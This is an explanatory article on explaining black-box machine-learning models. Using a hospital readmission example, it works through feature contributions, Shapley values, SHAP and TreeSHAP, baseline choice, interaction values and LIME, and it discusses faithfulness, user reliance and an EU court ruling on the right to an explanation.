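# Explaining black-box machine-learning models with feature contributions and charts, and why domain users still struggle with them

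## What a black-box model is and what an explanation of it is for

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a branch of machine learning, try to give people reasons for what a model does. A machine-learning model is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, that a computer has fitted to past examples and that turns inputs into an output. Many models predict well without providing any readable reason for their outputs. The most common remedy is to compute how much each input contributed to the output and show the results in a chart or heat map. Doctors, engineers and others who work with models often struggle with these charts, and some researchers have turned to another kind of transparency, showing users how other people responded to the model's outputs.

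### A model that predicts readmission

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients are likely to be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that a nurse can phone them first. Its data team trains a model on several years of records. The model's inputs, called features, are the patient's age, the number of admissions in the past year, a blood test result, and whether the patient lives alone. Its output is a probability of readmission. For one 71-year-old man the output is 38%, compared with an average of 15% for the hospital's patients. The nurse is a domain user, meaning someone who knows the field in which a model is used, in this case hospital discharge, but not machine learning.

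The nurse wants to know why the figure is 38%. A feature contribution, which many researchers call a feature attribution, measures how far one feature moved one output away from a reference value, called the baseline. Here the baseline is the average of 15%. A list in the standard format, with imaginary figures, might give this man +12 points for two earlier admissions, +8 for a poor kidney result, +6 for his age, and −3 because his daughter lives with him. These add up to 23 points, the gap between 15% and 38%.

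The nurse needs such a list only if she cannot read the model itself. A model is a black box if its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). If a vendor published a secret but simple model, the nurse could read it, but she still could not understand a published neural network with millions of fitted numbers.

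### One output or the whole model

A local explanation covers one output, such as the 38%, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many cases, for instance which features matter most across all the hospital's patients. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) write that a global explanation lets a person follow the model's whole logic, leading to every possible outcome, while a local one gives only the reasons for a single decision.

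Global and local explanations can differ and both be correct. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters globally may not matter in a particular case, and the reverse. A rare but alarming blood result may rank near the bottom of the hospital's overall list because few patients have it, yet account for most of one patient's score. A nurse relying on that ranking would look for the reason in the wrong place. Analysts often build global explanations from local ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* (2025) describes a common method, which is to average the size of each feature's contribution across all patients, ignoring its sign.

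### Explaining a black box or avoiding one

A post hoc explanation is computed after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly. According to Guidotti and colleagues, researchers generally accept decision trees, if-then rules, and linear models as readable. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a linear readmission model needs no separate explanation. But Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

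Researchers disagree about whether post hoc explanation is worth having. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the view that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Explaining a complex model therefore requires a second, simpler model that approximates it. Rudin disagrees that complex models are needed for accuracy when the data form a table of meaningful features, because simple and complex methods then usually perform about equally well after proper preparation. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from studying the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts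 use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well.

Readmission is the sort of problem Rudin has in mind, and readable models for it exist. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built them for pneumonia risk and 30-day readmission in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. According to the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, their method is often as accurate as an unrestricted model, and in the readmission study it handled hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of attributes. A person can read a model of that size only piece by piece, but each piece is an actual part of the model.

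So the hospital might do better to replace its black box than to explain it, but it may not be able to. The inputs may be scans, and Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Or the hospital may have bought the model from a firm that charges for each prediction. Rudin also observes that such a firm's profits would suffer if customers could use three rules instead. In those cases, the hospital's remaining option is to explain the model post hoc.

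### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the audiences for an explanation by what they know and what they want. Applied to the hospital, their scheme looks like this:

| Audience | In the hospital | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data team | Low | High | Find and repair faults |
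| Domain user | Nurse or doctor | High | Low | Decide whether to follow an output |
| Auditor | Compliance officer | Medium | Medium | Check fairness and compliance |
| Person affected | Patient | Low | Low | Understand or contest a decision |

The case for giving developers explanations is fairly strong, because explanations can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that exploits the ID number will pass the developers' accuracy tests and then fail on new patients, but a list of contributions with "patient ID" at the top reveals the fault immediately. They also trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but the explanation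 of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

The nurse must decide whether to act on a single prediction, the 38%, rather than which model to choose. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor checks this list against her medical knowledge before accepting or rejecting the prediction. The example is plausible, but it is not evidence from a trial, and it assumes that a doctor can tell from a few weighted symptoms when the model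 is wrong.

Dhar and colleagues match methods to these audiences. They think local explanations suit domain users and the people affected, while global ones suit developers and auditors. More surprisingly, they name developers and auditors as the best audience for LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods for computing contributions. They assign counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the inputs would have changed the output, to domain users and patients. This matching is a judgement about design, and they ran no experiment to support it. However, it fits poorly with the practice of giving contribution charts to nurses.

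### The right to contest: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In the European Union, people affected by automated decisions have a legal right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm replied that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score.

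The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, read the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, as giving her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the formula as the test. A company does not satisfy that right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

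The Court reasons that a person affected by a decision cannot effectively contest it if she does not understand the reasons for it. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not help the nurse, and it probably does not help the man of 71 either, as long as the nurse really does weigh the 38% and decide for herself.

### Faithfulness, over-reliance and under-reliance

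Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Suppose the readmission model ignores age and uses earlier admissions instead. Older patients tend to have more admissions, so an explanation based on age would track the model's outputs quite well, but the +6 for age would still be unfaithful.

Rudin finds this fault in a well-known analysis of COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. The example also shows a weakness in fidelity, a common measure that Guidotti and colleagues define as how accurately an explanation imitates the black box. Researchers measure fidelity by comparing outputs,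 but two models can agree on nearly every output while using different features.

Rudin goes further and argues that every post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. This argument is persuasive against an explanation offered as a stand-in for the whole model, but less so against a local list of contributions, which covers only one output. Lundberg and Lee require the contributions and the baseline to add up exactly to the model's output. But 23 points can be divided among four features in many ways, and a correct total doesn't show which division is faithful.

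A user over-relies on a model by following it when it is wrong. For example, a clerk might mistype a kidney result, so that the output for a sick woman drops to 6%. The nurse has seen her struggling for breath but leaves her off the call list because the figure is low. Under-reliance is rejecting a model when it is right. The 38% for the man of 71 may be sound, but the nurse takes him off the list because he seemed cheerful. "Right" and "wrong" need care when the output is a probability. If a patient with a correctly computed risk of 6% comes back, the model has not failed, since about six in a hundred such patients are expected to.

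Typing errors are a realistic source of trouble. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries in a COMPAS survey, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. Users can also make mistakes because they don't know what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission.

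### Where the methods came from and how common they are

Lists of feature contributions existed for particular kinds of model before anyone had a satisfactory method for all of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) aimed to provide one in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, partly because doctors were reluctant to use machine-learning models even though the models often performed better. In their opening example, which uses the passenger records of the *Titanic*, a model gave one passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with an average of 32%. Being female accounted for the entire increase, while travelling third class and being an adult both lowered her chance, the latter only slightly.

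Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and checked whether the output changed. This fails when either of two features is enough on its own to produce the output, because hiding only one changes nothing and both appear irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every combination of features and divided the credit among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. A general method also lets a hospital replace its model without teaching the staff a new kind of explanation.

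Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) later tested the idea on people in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. They gave 122 computer science students seven examples of a model's predictions and asked them to work out its output for four new cases, with pencil and paper and eight minutes for each set. Students predicted more accurately when they also saw the contributions. Practice could explain the gain for the 56 students who repeated the same task with contributions added, but the other 66 got a new task the second time and still did better with contributions. The models had three features, and one predicted how often crickets chirp. The participants were computing students imitating a model rather than professionals deciding whether to act on one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether contributions would help nurses.

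Two papers then made such explanations popular. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model around a single prediction. A year later Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME and the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, produce explanations of the same additive form, and proposed Shapley values as the common measure.

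Medical researchers often use SHAP to explain models that work on tables of patient data, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* calls it a "reference standard" for clinical work. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026) found explanation methods in 22 studies, about a third of those it reviewed. Of these, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. The use of explanation methods rose markedly in 2025.

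However, many studies still don't report any method for explaining their models. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found that only 16 of 169 studies did, seven of them using SHAP. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found 40 of 213, with heat maps among the most common techniques. About half of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) used some method, but plain rankings of feature importance outnumbered SHAP by 45 to 9.

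These counts cover research papers, and hospital wards may look different. Even in the research, little of the output would help the nurse. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) identified 64 studies with explanations, most often from SHAP. Most of these studies ranked features across all patients without interpreting any individual patient's prediction, and few connected the explanation to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did.

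## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together among the individual players. This is difficult because what one player adds may depend on who else is already playing. The same is true of a model's features. A poor kidney result might raise a patient's predicted risk slightly if she has never been in hospital and sharply if she has. Under Shapley's rule, players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount they add to the total. A player's final share is the average of these amounts over every possible order of joining. SHAP applies this rule with features as the players and the model's output as the total.

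### An example with three features

Suppose the hospital has a simpler readmission model with three yes-or-no features: A, an earlier admission; B, poor kidney function; and C, living alone. A reference patient with none of the three has a predicted risk of 10%. A woman with all three has a predicted risk of 42%, and the task is to divide the 32-point difference among A, B and C. These two outputs are not enough to do it. The analyst has to run the model on every combination of the features:

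| Features present | Predicted risk (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 20 |
| B | 16 |
| C | 12 |
| A and B | 40 |
| A and C | 22 |
| B and C | 18 |
| A, B and C | 42 |

C's contribution is easy to determine because it adds 2 points to any combination. A adds 10 points for a patient with healthy kidneys (from 10 to 20) but 24 for a patient with poor ones (from 16 to 40). B adds 6 points without A and 20 with it. Together, A and B add 30 points, which is 14 more than the sum of the 10 and 6 they add separately. This excess is an interaction, and we can't tell from the table which feature it belongs to.

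Three features can arrive in six orders. The next table shows how many points each feature adds on arrival.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 17 | 13 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 32, and so do the averages. Whichever of A and B is added later gets the whole 14-point interaction on top of its own effect. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each averages 7 points from the interaction. A's 17 is therefore the 10 points it adds alone plus 7, and B's 13 is 6 plus 7.

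### The formula and the properties behind it

For a model with *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all the features, and *S* is any set of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present, so the term in square brackets is what *i* adds to the output when it joins *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*. The features in *S* can arrive in |*S*|! orders, the remaining features can follow *i* in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders, and all *n* features can arrive in *n*! orders. For A in the example, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone, and 1/3 for B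 and C together. The formula gives 10/3 + 24/6 + 10/6 + 24/3 = 17, as before.

The main argument for using this formula is that it is the only rule with all four properties that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the output minus the baseline, here 42 − 10 = 32.
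- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every combination receive equal contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity, or additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models.

These properties are enough to find the answer without averaging over any orders. The example model's output is a constant 10, plus 10 if A is present, 6 if B is, 2 if C is, and another 14 if A and B are both present. By efficiency and the dummy property, A receives all of its own 10 points, B its 6 and C its 2. C has no effect on the 14-point part and receives none of it, while A and B play identical roles in it and must receive 7 each. By linearity, these amounts can be added, giving 17 for A, 13 for B and 2 for C. In general, Shapley values divide every interaction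 equally among the features that take part in it.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a property they call consistency. If a model is changed so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's contribution must not fall. Some plausible methods fail this test, including the Saabas method, a shortcut for decision trees. It credits features only in the order in which the tree uses them, which is like using one row of the table of orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a feature's Saabas score can fall when a developer makes the tree depend more on that feature.

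Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find the equal split natural by asking 33 people in the United States to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. In one of their four models, fever and cough added 2 points each and a further 6 when both were present, so the Shapley values are 5 and 5. Every method based on Shapley values matched the participants' consensus in all twelve cases. But fever and cough had identical roles in all the models, and few people would divide 10 points between them unequally. The participants never had to divide an interaction between unequal features such as A and B.

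The equal split also does not reflect cause and effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a proposal for "asymmetric" Shapley values, which deliberately give up symmetry and use only the orders that agree with known causes and effects. If poor kidney function leads to admissions and not the reverse, only the rows with B before A remain, and the contributions become A 24, B 6 and C 2.

### Changing the baseline

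The contributions change if the same woman is compared with a different reference patient, one who has had an earlier admission but has healthy kidneys and does not live alone. The baseline rises from 10% to 20%. A contributes 0, because both patients have had an earlier admission and swapping their values changes nothing. B is now always added to a record that includes an earlier admission, so it adds 20 points in every order, and C still adds 2. The total is 22 points, the difference between the 20% baseline and the woman's predicted 42%.

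| Reference patient | Baseline | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk factors | 10 | 17 | 13 | 2 | 42 |
| Earlier admission only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 42 |

Both rows use the same patient and the same model, and both calculations are correct. The upper row shows why her risk is higher than that of someone with no risk factors, and the lower row shows why it is higher than that of someone else who has been in hospital before. A nurse who saw the lower row alone, without being told the baseline, could easily conclude that the model ignores earlier admissions.

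The analyst has to choose a baseline that fits the user's question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: a row of zeros, the population average, a sample of training cases, or something made for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. A row of zeros is easy to program, but it is a poor baseline for patient data because no living patient has a blood pressure of zero.

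In industry, the natural baseline may be the machine's previous setting. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains recommendations from software that sets the pressure of an ore-grinding machine. In one case, with figures altered for confidentiality, the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar. Permission to make a slightly coarser product accounted for about −3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore for about +0.5. These contributions show an operator why today's recommendation differs from the last setting, which a comparison with an average setting would not do.

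### Filling in the absent features

Most models cannot run if an input such as the kidney result is missing, so to compute *v*(*S*), a method must substitute a value for every feature outside *S*. The example used the values of one reference patient, which Sarpong and Commey call the single-reference version. Analysts more often use a group of background patients and average the model's outputs, and there are two main ways to do this.

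The interventional version keeps the known features at the patient's own values and draws the others from the background patients, whatever the known values are:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional version averages only over cases that share the patient's known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the patient's record, *X* is the record of a random background patient, and 𝔼 means the average. The subscript *S* marks the known features, and *S* with a bar over it marks the rest.

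Suppose that none of the background patients lives alone and that 20% of them have poor kidney function, rising to 50% among those with an earlier admission. The analyst wants *v*(A), the output when only the earlier admission is known. The interventional version fills in poor kidney function 20% of the time and gives 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24. The conditional version fills it in 50% of the time, because the patient is known to have an earlier admission, and gives 30. Sarpong and Commey state that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise they lead to different contributions, so the Shapley formula gives a unique answer only once the analyst has decided what "absent" means.

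Researchers disagree about which version is right. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version but compute them by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this approximation is the correct definition and that the official one is mistaken. They attribute the confusion to a failure to distinguish observing a feature's value from setting it. They also argue that SHAP's theory has encouraged others to make flawed "improvements" to the software.

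Their argument is persuasive if the purpose is to find out what the model does with its inputs, because the conditional version can assign a contribution to a feature the model ignores, merely because it is correlated with one the model uses. But the interventional version can pair a normal red-cell measurement with a diagnosis of anaemia, and so use predictions for a patient who could not exist. The conditional version avoids such patients, though the analyst must estimate how all the features depend on each other, which is difficult when there are many. *Causal Shapley Values* offers a third definition, which uses causal knowledge to measure a feature's total effect on the prediction and separates its direct effect from its effect through other features.

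### Estimating contributions from a sample: KernelSHAP

The example needed eight runs of the model because each of three features could be present or absent. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,048,576 for twenty features and about 6 × 10²³ for the 79 features in a mortality dataset that Lundberg and colleagues analyse. Averaging over background patients multiplies the number of runs again. For a few models, the contributions can be calculated without these runs. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average. If each earlier admission adds 4 points and patients average half an admission, two earlier admissions contribute 4 × (2 − 0.5) = 6 points.

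For other models, KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations. It treats the contributions as the unknown coefficients of a linear formula, in which the output is the baseline plus the contributions of whichever features are present. Because of interactions, no such formula can match every combination, so KernelSHAP finds the one with the smallest weighted squared error. Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if a combination of *s* features has the weight

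$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

where the bracketed term is the number of combinations of that size. With ten features, each single-feature combination has a weight of 0.1, while each five-feature combination has a weight of about 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly full combinations therefore count most. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full combination, which forces the formula to match both of them and makes the contributions add up correctly.

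With three features, all the remaining weights are equal, and the fit is easy to do by hand. The output for A alone implies that A contributes 10 points. B and C together add 8, which leaves 24 of the 32 for A. The least-squares answer is halfway between 10 and 24, at 17. In the same way, B gets 13, halfway between 6 and 20, and C gets 2.

This calculation also shows why programmers sample each combination of features together with its complement, the combination of all the other features. They had known for years that this pairing reduces the error, but Fumagalli and colleagues gave the first general explanation. They proved that Shapley values depend only on the differences between each combination's output and its complement's. If the outputs for "A" and for "B and C" both rose by 5 points, A, B and C would still contribute 17, 13 and 2. Sampling in pairs removes the part of the model's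 behaviour that cannot affect the Shapley values. When no interaction involves more than two features, a single order and its reverse give exact contributions, a shortcut that *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) uses for insurance data. In the readmission example, the rows "A, B, C" and "C, B, A" average to 17, 13 and 2.

With more complicated interactions, a sample gives only an estimate, and two runs on the same patient can produce slightly different lists. Recent methods reduce this error. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits a richer formula than KernelSHAP's, but only to the part of the model's behaviour that affects the Shapley values. On the 79-feature mortality data, using 5,864 combinations, its mean squared error was about a quarter of that of the best earlier method and less than a tenth of that of an improved version of KernelSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average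 rank over eight test problems, but the best earlier method was still slightly more accurate on a language model with 14 features and an image model with 16.

To choose combinations more efficiently, *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical approximation to the outputs seen so far, then picks whichever combination should reveal most about the Shapley values. This helps when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, for example when it means retraining the model. Choosing the combinations also takes time, which *ShapleyOG* (Rundel and Witter, 2026) cuts by up to a factor of a thousand at the same accuracy. FastSHAP, which *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes, trains a separate neural network to return all the contributions for a new case in one step. This makes each explanation quick to compute, but the contributions are themselves predictions from a second black-box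 model.

Reported speedups over KernelSHAP need some care because they depend on how many samples it uses. Darm and colleagues computed contributions for the grinding machine from the slopes of the optimiser's output, and their results had correlations above 0.99 with KernelSHAP's for nearly all inputs. Their method took 7.7 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 363 seconds with 1,000 samples, about 47 times as long. But they also found that KernelSHAP gave stable results with about 100 samples, which took 38 seconds. Their method is about five times faster than that, which is still enough to matter to an operator waiting for an explanation.

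### Exact contributions for trees: TreeSHAP

A decision tree sends each patient left or right at a series of splits until she reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Many of the most popular models for tabular data add up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, a method for computing exact Shapley values for such models. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's contribution in the whole model is the sum of its contributions in the individual trees. Within one tree, the many possible combinations of features lead to the same few leaves, so the method doesn't have to evaluate each combination separately.

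TreeSHAP therefore tracks all the combinations together as it moves down a tree, recording what proportion of them would reach each branch. It keeps a separate record for each size of combination because the Shapley weights depend on size. At each leaf, it calculates how much the leaf's number adds to or subtracts from the contribution of each feature on the path. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every new feature. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce stable contributions.

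TreeSHAP still needs a rule for absent features. The standard version, called path-dependent, uses the counts of training patients stored in the tree. If the tree splits on an absent feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients took each. This is fast and needs no background data, but the result can depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose the training data are the background patients from before, and a tree splits first on earlier admission and then on kidney function. The method finds *v*(A) from the branch for patients with an earlier admission, half of whom have poor kidneys, and gets 30. If the tree splits on kidney function first, the method weights the two kidney branches 20 to 80 and gets 24. The two trees give the same prediction for every patient but different explanations. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*,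 acknowledge this inconsistency but note that the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is efficient.

Analysts may not notice which version they are using. According to its documentation, SHAP by default uses the interventional version if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent version if not. The documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random cases as background data.

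The default units are also worth checking. For a yes-or-no model built with XGBoost, a popular program for fitting trees, SHAP explains the log-odds by default. These are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In these units the woman's contributions are about 1.00 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.14 for C, which add up to the rise from −2.20 (10%) to −0.32 (42%). SHAP can give contributions in percentage points, like those in the nurse's list, only with the interventional version.

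Wettenstein and colleagues have since made the path-dependent calculation faster. In their method, if every other feature is present with probability *p*, A adds 10 + 14*p* points on average, because B is present to produce the interaction with probability *p*. Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives 10 + 7 = 17, A's Shapley value. The expression for a real tree is longer, but evaluating it at eight fixed values of *p* gives the Shapley value to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In twelve tests on an ordinary processor, the method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.8. It also stayed accurate on trees more than 32 levels deep, where TreeSHAP's contributions no longer added up to the output.

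XGBoost adopted the method in June 2026, according to its *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* release notes. On graphics processors, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) was faster than this method in 17 of 18 tests, by an average factor of about 5.5. A nurse looking at one patient's prediction wouldn't notice these gains, because the older TreeSHAP could already explain 1,000 cases from a small model in four milliseconds. The gains are useful for explaining a large model's predictions across a whole dataset, and above all for computing interactions.

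### Showing the interactions

A contribution of 17 for A could mean that A adds 17 points to everyone's risk or, as here, 10 points to some people's and 24 to others'. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that, in general, individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. To show these interactions, Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values, which replace the list with a square table. The diagonal holds each feature's main effect, and every other cell holds half of the interaction between two features.

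| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary contribution, so the table contains everything in the list and also shows where the 14 points came from. Like the list, the table depends on the baseline. When the baseline is the reference patient with an earlier admission, the interaction disappears from the table and B's main effect becomes 20.

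In the mortality data, interaction values showed that being male raised the predicted risk of death at every age, and raised it most at about 60. Ordinary contributions had hidden this pattern. A systolic blood pressure of 180 also contributed very different amounts to different people's scores, mostly because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in the young than in the old. In the kidney data, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood levels of urea, a waste product, were also high. A doctor might recognise this as a sign of inflammation, but these patterns describe the models, and only a medical study could confirm that they hold for patients.

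Interactions may involve more than two features, and researchers have proposed several ways to divide an output among groups of features up to a chosen size. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists several, including the Shapley–Taylor index, Faith-Shap and *n*-Shapley values. If a model contains no interactions among more than *n* features, *n*-Shapley values recover its structure completely. The software library shapiq computes these indices for any model, and its documentation describes a path-dependent and an interventional mode for trees.

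Speed used to be the main obstacle. Estimating the pairwise interactions in the kidney dataset by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time. TreeSHAP made computing them practical, and in ten tests the method of Wettenstein and colleagues was between 3.8 and 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of about 13. For interactions among six features, it was about 1,200 times as fast as the previous best method. The remaining obstacle is the length of the output. The mortality model has 79 features, so a complete table for one patient lists 3,081 pairwise interactions in addition to the 79 main effects.

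## Local approximations, gradients and heat maps

Shapley values require a model's output for many combinations of features. This is manageable for a patient record with twenty entries, but it takes too long for a photograph with 50,000 pixels or a prompt with thousands of words. Analysts therefore often use methods that need less information about the model's behaviour. LIME fits a simple formula to the outputs near one case, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM use the slopes of the model's function, and occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the input is hidden.

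### LIME

LIME needs only a case and the ability to run the model on altered copies of it. The analyst first divides the case into parts a person can recognise, such as words in a text or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. LIME then makes thousands of copies with random parts removed or greyed out, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Finally, it fits a small linear model to the weighted outputs. The coefficients of this linear model are the contributions.

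Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the best simple model *g*:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f* is the black box, *x* is the case, *z* is an altered copy of *x*, and *z*′ is a row of ones and zeros showing which parts of *x* the copy still has. *G* is the set of linear models, and the penalty Ω rules out any model with more than a chosen number of features. *D* is the distance between the copy and *x*, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance.

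The readmission model from the Shapley example shows why the width matters. The woman has an earlier admission (A), has poor kidney function (B) and lives alone (C). Suppose the sample contains all eight combinations equally often and *D*² is the number of features removed. The fitted coefficients, in percentage points, are then:

| Kernel width σ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 24 | 20 | 2 |
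| 1 | 20.2 | 16.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 2 |
| Very large | 17 | 13 | 2 |

With a narrow kernel, only copies missing at most one feature carry much weight. B is present in nearly all the copies that show what A does, so A gets the whole 14-point interaction. B gets it too, so the coefficients add up to 46 points, although the woman's risk is only 32 points above the reference patient's. With a very wide kernel, B is present in half the copies, so A gets half the interaction. This row matches the Shapley values, but only because the model has no interaction among more than two features.

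Changing the kernel width can reverse a coefficient's sign. If the interaction were −16 points instead of +14, A's coefficient would be +2 with a very wide kernel and −6 with a very narrow one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that such reversals occur in the version of LIME for tables and can affect features ranked near the top. It describes the software's default width as satisfactory, but *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers are still debating how to choose a width.

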